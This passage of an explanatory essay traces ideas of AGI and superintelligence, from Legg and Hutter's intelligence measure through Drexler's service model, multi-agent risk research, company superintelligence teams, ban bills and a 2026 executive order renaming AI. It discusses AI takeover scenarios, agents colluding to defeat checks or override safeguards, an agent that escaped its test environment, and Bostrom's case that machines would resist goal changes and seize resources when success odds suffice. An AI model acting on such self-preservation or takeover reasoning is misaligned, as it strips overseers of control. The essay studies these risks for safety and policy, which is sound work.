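| Agent B's expected reward | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0135 |

Agent B performs perfectly in the complex environment, yet it scores only about an eighth as much as agent A because the simple environment counts 128 times as much. Going from zero to a perfect score in the complex environment adds less to an agent's total than a gain of 0.01 in the simple one. For the same reason, Deep Blue gets a very low score. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic learning program that counts which actions have led to rewards, since that program can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

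Nobody can compute K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but can't be used directly as a test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to derive a practical test from it. Others object to the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few at or below 100. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to simplicity.

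The most damaging objection came from Hutter himself. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, much as the length of a sentence depends on the language. If a different reference machine can describe the complex environment in 2 bits but needs 9 for the simple one, the weights become 1/4 and 1/512, so agent B scores 0.25 and agent A scores less than 0.002. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) concluded that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of machine. Somebody still has to decide which tasks count most, as with the definitions of AGI that average over human abilities.

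Even if everyone agreed on the weights, a single score would not imply a single mind. Legg and Hutter define the agent only by its inputs and outputs. A gigantic look-up table would count as intelligent if it performed well enough, and so would a thousand programs that shared one connection to the outside. But their framework has only one agent and one stream of reward, and it treats everyone else, including the people the agent is supposed to serve, as part of the environment.

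### What the g factor can and can't support

Goertzel liked that "AGI" echoed the g factor. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced g in the early twentieth century to describe how people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Legg and Hutter discuss it as one of several theories of human intelligence. They note that g is a statistical correlation and that people can still have distinct abilities. A popular compromise among psychologists puts g at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities, such as a musical sense, below it.

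Blili-Hamelin and colleagues collect several objections to g and argue that they also apply to AGI. The first is that factor analysis, the statistical method behind g, can show that one common cause would explain the correlations but can't rule out other explanations. For example, good schooling might improve reading and arithmetic separately. A second objection is that validation is circular, since researchers check intelligence tests against other intelligence tests. A third is that the tests can be unfair, because stereotypes and teachers' expectations affect some groups more than others.

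A defender can reply that g is just a name for the correlations. This avoids much of the trouble, but it also removes any reason to expect the same pattern in machines. Human brains are built alike, whereas Deep Blue beat the world chess champion and could do nothing else. Language models do tend to improve at many tasks together as companies make them larger. That could reflect one underlying ability, or more data and computing power could simply help with most tasks.

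Universal intelligence is a weighted sum of scores, so it can be calculated even if those scores are not correlated. Similarly, a decathlete's total score does not show that throwing a javelin and running 1,500 metres use the same faculty.

### From one agent to one winner

The fourth claim is about power. Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. A democratic world government, a global dictatorship or a machine that nobody could resist would all qualify, so a singleton doesn't have to be a single mind. Bostrom connected singletons to superintelligence by arguing that the first project to build it might gain a large enough lead to take control, especially in a fast takeoff. His 2014 book also considers outcomes with many competing powers.

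If one agent will control the future, the most important question is what goals that agent has. Researchers working on this question try to align one goal-directed system with one principal, meaning the person or organisation whose wishes it should follow. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) say that most current methods are designed for a single powerful system. Their examples include training on human feedback, training on a written list of principles, and monitoring a model's written reasoning.

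Three kinds of problem got less attention. Systems that are safe alone may behave badly together. Two perfectly obedient agents may come into conflict because their owners want incompatible things. And even a perfectly aligned system can make its owner dangerously powerful.

The word "AGI" is at most part of the reason for this emphasis. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, blames an older habit of thinking of intelligence as a property of minds. Human minds are the only high-level intelligence people know, and the standard model of a rational agent began as an idealised human decision-maker. Bostrom warned readers not to assume that machines would be like people, and asked them to consider the vast space of possible minds. Drexler replied that minds occupy only a small part of the space of possible intelligent systems.

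There are also practical reasons to begin with one system. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe that groups of advanced agents were still rare and that the simpler single-agent problem was still unsolved. Researchers might have started there even if they had never heard of AGI. Nor has the term stopped researchers from considering alternatives. Drexler called a collection of services "general intelligence" in his subtitle, and Tomašev and colleagues kept "AGI" in their title. But both first had to argue against the default picture of a single system, which suggests that it had some influence on their readers.

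### General ability without a general agent

Drexler proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", or CAIS, as another way to get general ability. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document or designing a part. Some services develop new services, so if a client needs something that no existing system can do, they build a system for it. Drexler (2019) said in a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, that "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI", because this process can make the collection of services as broad as any AGI, although no part of it needs to be.

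Drexler's favourite example is translation. A superhuman translation system might need deep knowledge of history, law and geophysics, but its task is only to turn one text into another. That task ends when the translation is finished, and it doesn't require money, self-preservation or long-term plans. Drexler concludes that great knowledge doesn't by itself produce far-reaching goals.

CAIS also describes a different way an intelligence explosion might happen. AI systems would automate more and more of AI research, such as searching for better network designs, and progress would speed up without any system rewriting itself. MIRI's problem of how a machine can trust its successor would then be less urgent, because a new version could be released or held back based on separate tests.

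Drexler disputes the idea that a collection of rational agents must act like one big agent. An old puzzle about voting shows why it need not. Suppose three services rank three plans:

- The first prefers X to Y and Y to Z.
- The second prefers Y to Z and Z to X.
- The third prefers Z to X and X to Y.

When several AI services decide by majority vote, the group can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even if each service's own preferences are consistent. No single scale of value then describes the group's choices. Designers can also use disagreement between services by having some propose plans and others compete to find faults in them.

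Under this model, safety researchers would study how to keep tasks bounded, how to stop proposers and critics from colluding, and when a set of services starts to behave like an agent that nobody intended. They would also train models to predict what people approve of, using sources such as laws, news, fiction and advice columns. They would spend less time on how to give one agent the right permanent goals. Drexler still wanted research on agents, since people would build some anyway. He warned that AI services could help criminals, produce addictive products and make dangerous agents easier to build.

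His claim that general-purpose agents would offer "no compelling value" has held up less well. Companies now sell such agents for office work and programming, because customers would rather hand over a whole job than divide it into bounded tasks.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to the idea in December 2025, when such agents were spreading. In their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, general ability first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. For a financial report, one agent might assign the work, a second look for news and company filings, a third extract the revenue figures and a fourth run the analysis. The first would then write the summary. Part of their argument is that a business has no reason to pay for the best model when a cheaper specialist will do. Common standards that let agents find and instruct one another make such networks easier to build.

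Patchwork AGI could emerge gradually, as agents acquire skills, or suddenly, if somebody introduces a much better program for dividing up the work. Either way, people might not notice. A company can test its own model before release, but nobody is responsible for testing a network formed from many companies' products. If agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow tasks, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense.

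They suggest that researchers look for tasks that groups of agents regularly complete but no single member could, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They also propose four layers of defence: the design of the markets in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. For example, agents would trade in an environment cut off from the open internet and real financial systems, and a person would approve actions that affect the outside world.

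The isolation looks hard to maintain. The agent that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had broken out of its test environment, and companies earn money from agents because the agents can act on real systems. But some rules for interaction would be useful even if the patchwork hypothesis is wrong. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that a single, self-contained AGI would still have to deal with weaker agents, institutions and people. It also describes a gap between verifying each agent and being sure the whole system is safe.

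### More than one person and more than one system

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) classifies delegation to AI by how many people give instructions and how many AI systems receive them. One person instructing one system is "single/single delegation". The other three types are single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi, with the number of people first. According to the paper, most technical work on catastrophic risk from AI had been about single/single delegation.

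Critch and Krueger don't expect that situation to last. If somebody builds a powerful system that does what one person wants, other people will try to share control of it, and its makers may disagree about how to use it. The makers will also want to sell copies, and competitors will imitate it. So a solution for one person and one system soon leads to a world of many people and many systems. They call this the multiplicity thesis.

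Progress on the simpler problem of controlling individual systems can then make things worse, because it encourages companies to release them before anyone understands how they interact. In the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, rival traders' algorithms reacted to one another and prices plunged. Critch and Krueger worry about similar effects when algorithms control much more than share prices.

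They also describe a disaster for which no single developer is responsible. Group A releases a powerful system that is harmless because it lacks one key ability. Group B publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and A's system finds and uses it. Neither group built the resulting system alone or planned for its safety, and people may be unable to stop it.

For this reason their central concept is "prepotent" AI, rather than AGI or superintelligence. A prepotent AI would affect the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop it. It could be prepotent without being intelligent in every way, just as a virus can kill an animal without being cleverer than the animal, because the virus only has to get past the immune system.

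ARCHES lists 29 research directions. Twelve concern one person and one system, and the other seventeen involve more people, more systems or both, including ways for several parties to share control over what a system does. Critch and Krueger thought researchers should begin on these problems before powerful systems made them urgent. They admit that diplomacy might be enough. Governments, for example, agreed to ban ozone-damaging chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. But interacting AI systems might not give people years to negotiate, as the ozone problem did.

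Hammond and colleagues, in a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort the failures by what the agents want:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- Collusion: agents cooperate when people want them to compete.

Aligning each agent with its owner does not by itself solve any of these problems. Suppose two shops each tell an agent to set prices that maximise profit. If the agents learn that neither gains from undercutting the other, both shops get what they asked for, but customers pay more.

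Small errors can also add up. An agent that is right 95 percent of the time may be good enough on its own, but a chain of ten such agents, each relying on the one before, is right only about 60 percent of the time if their errors are independent.

Hammond and colleagues' main practical complaint in the report is that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. They want developers to test models in groups, for example to see whether agents collude or override safeguards together. They also want secure ways for agents to make agreements, and legal rules for harms that no single system caused. They suggest learning from financial regulators, who have long dealt with many automated traders at once. Collusion matters for alignment research too, because several proposals for making AI safer use one model to check another, and the two might collude.

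### One model, many copies

One objection to all these alternatives is that single general models did arrive. Drexler expected developers to build broad ability by combining focused components, but one language model can now translate, write software, discuss medicine and prove theorems. A person can also do much of the financial report in Tomašev's example with a single model. On breadth, the first of the four claims, the people who talked about "an AGI" were closer to the truth than Drexler was.

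But a general model doesn't have to work as one agent. Hammond and colleagues note that software is easy to duplicate, so companies spread the huge cost of training a model over millions of running copies. In 2026 OpenAI's researchers got more working time out of agents than they put in themselves, which is possible only if agents work in parallel or much faster than people. In a team, one copy can plan a project, others carry out the parts, and another check the results. Whether to count such a team as one agent or several depends partly on the question being asked. An engineer looking for a flaw in the model's training may treat all the copies as one system, but an investigator tracing a leaked password has to distinguish the copy that leaked it from the rest.

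The fourth claim has been the least accurate so far, because no company or model has power over all the others. This could still change if one company got far enough ahead, so research on concentrated power remains worthwhile. That research would also have to cover a few companies together holding most of the power, with AI systems that obey them.

Using copies of the same model makes research on single systems more important in one respect, because any flaw in the model is present in every copy. It also reduces the safety gained by adding more checkers. If each checker misses one dangerous action in ten, three checkers with independent errors would all miss only one in a thousand, while three copies with the same blind spot would still miss one in ten. A team of proposers and critics therefore needs critics that fail in different ways, and giving copies of one model different instructions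 may not achieve that.

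## How "superintelligence" moved from philosophy to government

"AGI" usually refers to a machine that can do what people do, while "superintelligence" refers to one that does it far better. For decades, mostly philosophers, futurists and science-fiction writers used the word "superintelligence". After 2023, companies began naming teams after it, and campaigners began asking governments to ban the technology. In 2026 the American president told federal agencies to use the term for all AI.

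### Bostrom's definition

In his 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom kept most of Good's 1965 idea of an ultraintelligent machine. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the cleverest people in nearly every field, and he counted wisdom and social skills as well as creativity in science. It could be a computer, a network of computers or brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and it might or might not be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community, arguing that they can do things no individual can but are not intellects and are worse than a person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

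The paper was mainly a forecast. Bostrom estimated that matching the brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, compared this with the trend in computer hardware, and argued that superhuman AI could arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, defines the term as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. It describes three forms:

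- Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A simulated brain running at 10,000 times normal speed would get more than four years of thinking into an afternoon, enough to write a doctoral thesis.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group or person across many general fields.
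- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, roughly as people are cleverer than other animals. Giving a chimpanzee more time would not help it to understand calculus.

In 1998 Bostrom had ruled out the scientific community as a superintelligence, but his book included a collective form. The two positions are compatible, because today's scientists fall well short of the standard he set in the book. Still, a superintelligence no longer had to be anything like a single mind. Bostrom also thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two.

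AGI and superintelligence therefore differ mostly in level. A machine that matched an average office worker at every mental task would be an AGI in Goertzel's sense but far below a superintelligence. The definition in OpenAI's charter falls between the two, since it requires a system to outperform people but doesn't say by how much. Bostrom's "greatly" doesn't specify a margin either, and he admitted that his definition was vague. The vagueness did little harm in a book about what might happen one day, but it is a bigger problem in a law.

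### Who acted on the book

The book became a bestseller. Musk recommended it in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, for research on keeping AI beneficial. In February Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject, in an essay arguing that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI that December.

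This is good evidence that wealthy people took the book seriously. It is weaker evidence that the book changed their minds, and weaker still that the word "superintelligence" did. Before the book came out, Musk had already invested in DeepMind and said he had done so partly to keep an eye on AI. Altman seems to have taken the argument from Bostrom but not the term. His essay used a phrase of his own, "superhuman machine intelligence", which he shortened to SMI.

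Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, sent Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence to 193 fellows of the AAAI and asked when they expected such a system. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose ten to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years and 25 percent never. Etzioni concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. But Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in a reply that he had asked only about timing. Someone who expects a danger in thirty years may still want to start preparing.

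### What the companies used it for

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The team was led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment work. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. It wrote that it was focusing on superintelligence rather than AGI to stress a much higher level of capability, and that it had chosen the harder target because it was unsure how fast the technology would develop.

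OpenAI was unusually explicit that it used "superintelligence" to indicate which problem it had chosen to work on. People can check the work of a system about as able as themselves, but they may not be able to check the work of a superintelligence, so OpenAI's team planned to build an automated researcher to help. The team tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers.

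The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, from several unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised fifth. OpenAI had publicly promised a specific share, but the promise never became a requirement of the kind van Lente and Rip described, perhaps because nobody outside the company could see how it allocated its computing power.

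After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever used the word in the name of his next company, Safe Superintelligence Inc., which he founded with two partners in June 2024. The company announced that its only goal and product was a safe superintelligence, and that it would sell nothing else first. It raised $1 billion that September, and in April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion. It had no customers and little to show investors except its founders and its goal, so it needed the name to attract both money and staff.

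Meta used the term even more clearly to recruit. Mark Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 under Alexandr Wang, after Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Wang's company, Scale AI. Altman said that Meta was offering some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A month later Zuckerberg described the product, a "personal superintelligence" that would know its users well and help them with their own goals, probably through smart glasses. A machine could fit that description without outperforming humanity at virtually everything.

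Wang, Meta's AI chief, has since used the word in its older sense. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes his recent warning that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Yet he leads a laboratory named after superintelligence. He may see no contradiction, since a company can aim for a less extreme version, but then the laboratory's name and his warning refer to different things.

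In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who had left DeepMind and now ran Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to pursue "humanist superintelligence", by which he meant AI that stays within limits, serves people and often works on one area at a time. His main example was medicine, where a Microsoft system had diagnosed about 85 percent of a set of difficult published cases, compared with 20 percent for doctors working without their usual books and colleagues.

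Bostrom's definition excludes a machine that beats every doctor at diagnosis but can do nothing else, just as it excludes Deep Blue. Suleyman kept the word "super" but dropped the requirement that a system exceed humans in "virtually all domains". This could be good for safety, because a system limited to diagnosis has fewer ways to take power. The change also let Microsoft claim progress towards superintelligence with a product that Bostrom's critics would not have objected to.

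### Campaigns to ban it

The companies' announcements gave campaigners a goal to oppose. In March 2023, before most of these teams existed, the Future of Life Institute had organised an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for six months. That limit was tied to one model, and within a couple of years many ordinary products had passed it. The institute's next big appeal, the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, based its limit on a level of ability instead. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Its preamble noted that leading AI companies had the stated goal of building systems that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

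More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The high threshold probably helped attract signatures, because someone who uses a chatbot at work or owns shares in an AI company can oppose superintelligence without giving up anything they have now.

The statement's wording soon reached Congress. In March 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the call for a prohibition in the findings of a draft bill. However, the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of data centers regardless of the kind of AI they ran. In September, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* announced legislation aimed directly at superintelligence,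 with the stated purpose of stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control".

Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the resulting bill, give two ways for a system to qualify:

1. It shows, or someone could easily modify it to show, capabilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks.
2. It has sufficient capabilities to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the American government.

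The first test sets a much lower bar than Bostrom's definition. It uses "match" instead of "greatly exceed" and "a broad range" instead of "virtually all", which makes it closer to the definitions of AGI. A prosecutor could argue that GPT-6 Astra already passes it, despite its low score on the Remote Labor Index. The second test does not mention general intelligence. It resembles Critch and Krueger's idea of prepotent AI, which is dangerous because people can't stop it, even if its abilities are narrow.

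So a supporter who thinks the bill would ban only future machines might also be backing a ban on existing ones. The bill would create a federal agency to supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until the agency had rules in place.

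*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, worked on safety at OpenAI and said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

Sanders returned to the subject on December 2, 2026, when he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He said that the experts' fears might prove misplaced but that he "would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). The declaration had no legal force, because only a president can declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national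 emergency* (Curi, 2026), he plans to reintroduce the ban in 2027. His allies will have a majority in the Senate by then, but many of them have not committed to a ban, and Trump could veto one.

### The executive order

On September 22, 2026, the day before Sanders unveiled his bill, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that AI should be called "super intelligence". Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reported that the new name would go into official documents. Trump thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He also presented the technology as a race, saying "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (quoted in Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*).

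Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first got 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Keeping "artificial intelligence" was not an option, so the poll isn't evidence that even his followers wanted a change.

A week after the speech, on September 29, Trump signed Executive Order 14434. He posted two pages of it, signed by him and six technology executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Trump later said that anyone who still used the old term was "the enemy".

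According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other public communications, as far as the law allows. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the term "artificial intelligence". Super Intelligence also has the same legal definition that artificial intelligence already has in federal law, which is any machine-based system that can, for objectives people have set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

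The definition applies to every AI system, including spam filters, programs that recommend films, and systems that the researchers of 1955 would have found unremarkable. But the White House justified the new name by pointing to frontier systems, which it said far exceed what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" was new.

The name "artificial intelligence" was also branding. John McCarthy chose it in 1955 for a proposal to fund a summer workshop, and Sinha writes that McCarthy wanted to distinguish the project from cybernetics, the dominant approach at the time. In Sinha's view, both names mislead because they invite people to compare software with human minds. But unlike "super intelligence", McCarthy's phrase was not already in use for something else. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (Tech Times UK, 2026) objected to this reuse of an existing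 term six days before Trump signed, and the military news site Defense One published an explainer on the term's original meaning, *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026), within hours of his speech.

The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of SI to Congress and to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. Kratsios may have sent a proposal to the president privately, but no new definition had become public by December 6, when Giella was still using the order's definition to explain the term.

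### Who complied

The day after the federal order, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a state order that keeps "artificial intelligence" in state use whatever the federal government calls it. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) calls it an "executive order declaring the obvious". The order was partly a joke at Trump's expense, but Newsom signed it together with laws on automated dismissals, workplace surveillance and AI in medicine, and companies have to know which systems those laws cover.

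Wiley warned that federal language could diverge from state laws, international standards and companies' own rules. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, also saw a terminology problem for people who run AI compliance programmes, although the legal definitions stayed the same for now. A company that sells to the federal government and operates in California may need to use both the federal and state terms in paperwork for the same product.

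Federal bodies adopted the new name quickly, at least in prominent places. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI standards, posted a notice that it was updating its communications. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no authority from Congress.

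Giella found that officials had mostly complied by early December but still used "AI" further down the page. The State Department called Pax Silica, its programme to secure the supply chain for AI, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times in the same text. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed had "AI" in their names. Even the White House's web page for the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), has the menu entry "Lead the World in AI".

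Austin held that words of this kind work only when the speaker has the right authority. Trump can tell federal agencies what to write, but not Congress, the states or the public. So far, his decree has been most effective in headings. Representative Ted Lieu of California said that Congress would keep "artificial intelligence" and use "SI" only for a frontier model that had reached superintelligence or was close to it. In *Intelligence(s) rebranded* (2026), the British linguist Tony Thorne asks whether such labels should depend on consensus or decree.

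### Whether a ban still has an object

If "super intelligence" means all AI, anyone who calls for a ban on superintelligence has to explain that they don't mean to ban ordinary AI such as spam filters. The technology industry usually writes the term as one word and the government writes it as two capitalized words, but the two sound the same in a speech.

| Definition | Spam filter | As good as an average professional at most desk work | Far better than everyone at nearly everything |
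|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | No | No | Yes |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | No | No | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's bill (2026) | No | Probably | Yes |
| Executive order (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A law is fairly well protected from this because it can define its own terms. Sanders and Casar's bill does, so the order would not change what the bill prohibits. However, its definition uses the phrase "artificial intelligence system", so that line would need redrafting if Congress replaced the term throughout federal law.

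The word is easier to misread in slogans, petitions and opinion polls, since people often respond to them without reading a definition. An opponent of the ban could say that Sanders wants to outlaw the technology that the White House is promoting to schoolchildren through a competition. In international talks, two delegations could argue about whether to restrict "super intelligence" while using the term for different technologies. Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council in September that governments should not create new international structures that might hold back SI, by which he meant AI in general. Sanders and Casar want international agreements against superintelligence, by which they mean something much narrower.

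There is no evidence so far that a law or petition has lost its intended meaning in this way. No agency is known to have used the new name to dismiss a call for a ban, and no court has had to decide what the word means. Sanders, Wang and Lieu all kept using the word in its older sense after the order, apparently without being misunderstood. The confusion Giella documents is mostly about which name officials should write.

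Ten weeks is a short time, however, and Congress has not yet debated the ban under the new vocabulary. The new vocabulary could also increase support for the ban, because someone who hears the government announce an era of super intelligence may conclude that the dangerous machine already exists and want it banned sooner. Trump said on December 4 that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful with it.

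The order is unusually close to a substitution test, because the name changed while the technology and the legal definition stayed the same. If the name affects research, agencies should start funding different work under the new name. The Energy Department's awards are an early sign that they haven't. One of the 12 projects is MAESTRO, a "Multi-agent AI Expert" for reasoning about what lies underground. Its scientists would presumably have proposed the same work under either name.

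## Research against a machine of unlimited ability

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence only compares a machine with people. A machine could outperform everyone at everything and still be unable to forecast the weather a year ahead. But "super" suggests no upper limit, and many researchers have tried to work out how to make a machine safe if it could do almost anything. The usual argument has three steps:

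1. The machine outperforms people at everything, so it can reach almost any goal, even if they try to stop it.
2. People can't reliably judge its work, because it understands more than they do.
3. Therefore only its goals can make it safe.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that the first superintelligence might well be "unrivalled", able to bring about almost any outcome and to defeat any attempt to interfere, so its makers should give it a friendly top goal. He expected the machine to keep that goal for the same reason that a friend who cares about you would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you.

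Like Good, he wanted people to build the machine early. A superintelligence could cure diseases and prevent other catastrophes, such as a war fought with nanotechnology, so he judged that building it carefully but as soon as possible would minimise the overall risk.

### Intelligence without good intentions

Nine years later, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out two general claims about how such a machine might behave. One, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any final goal could go with almost any level of intelligence. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

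One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is right and do it. Bostrom replied that this might be true of a fully rational being, but a machine could be superb at planning without being fully rational. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. The man's preference may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly to satisfy it.

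The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom noted that it doesn't mean engineers could easily give a machine any goal they chose, and it can't be used to predict which goals training will produce. Developers train today's models on human writing and human approval, so the models' goals are hardly a random draw from all possible goals. The thesis removes one reason for confidence, the idea that intelligence brings good intentions, but it doesn't show how likely bad intentions are.

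The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. One is to stay in existence, because a dismantled machine can't finish its job. Another is to keep its present goals, though an agent might change them to win a partner's trust. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom disliked the word because it suggested an inner urge, which people don't need in order to have good reasons for doing something, such as filing their tax returns.

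Bostrom's paperclip example from 2003 illustrates both theses. Well-meaning programmers mistakenly give a superintelligence the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It has no malice towards people, but it turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists every attempt to change its goal.

The danger depends heavily on the machine's ability. Suppose a machine can make a million paperclips by obeying its owners, or try to seize the world's factories and make a billion if it succeeds and none if it fails. A machine designed to make as many paperclips as possible would do better on average by trying if its chance of success were above one in a thousand.

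Suppose a machine wants a million units of something and no more, and that obeying produces them 99 percent of the time. Rebelling then makes sense only if its chance of success is above 99 percent. A machine of nearly unlimited ability would meet that condition, so even this modest goal becomes dangerous. For any weaker machine, limiting the goal gives a lot of protection.

### Whether intelligence brings power

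Critics have disputed the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater power. In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski asked how Stephen Hawking would get an unwilling cat into a carrier, and recalled that the Australian army lost a war against emus in the 1930s. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, that there is no evidence any of them is unlimited, and that thinking alone can't replace slow experiments.

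The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as "normal technology", distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and institutions. In this view, people can decide how much power a machine gets, however intelligent it is.

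Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models the delay that experiments cause. A simulated researcher chooses which idea to test next from a pool in which a fraction *r* are productive. With probability β it picks the best idea, and otherwise it picks at random. The chance that the next test is productive is therefore

β + (1 − β)r

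If one idea in ten is productive, a researcher with intelligence β = 0.9 picks a productive one 91 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a researcher with β = 0.1. The more intelligent researcher is about 4.8 times as fast. This ratio grows as good ideas get rarer, but it never exceeds nine. In the simulations, even a researcher who always picked productive ideas needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one.

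The limit of nine is partly built into the model, because the researcher can only choose from a list. A real researcher might design an experiment that tests a hundred ideas at once, or replace an experiment with a calculation. Luuk also accepts that the delays limit purely digital work much less. That exception covers a lot of AI research, although large training experiments still have to wait for chips.

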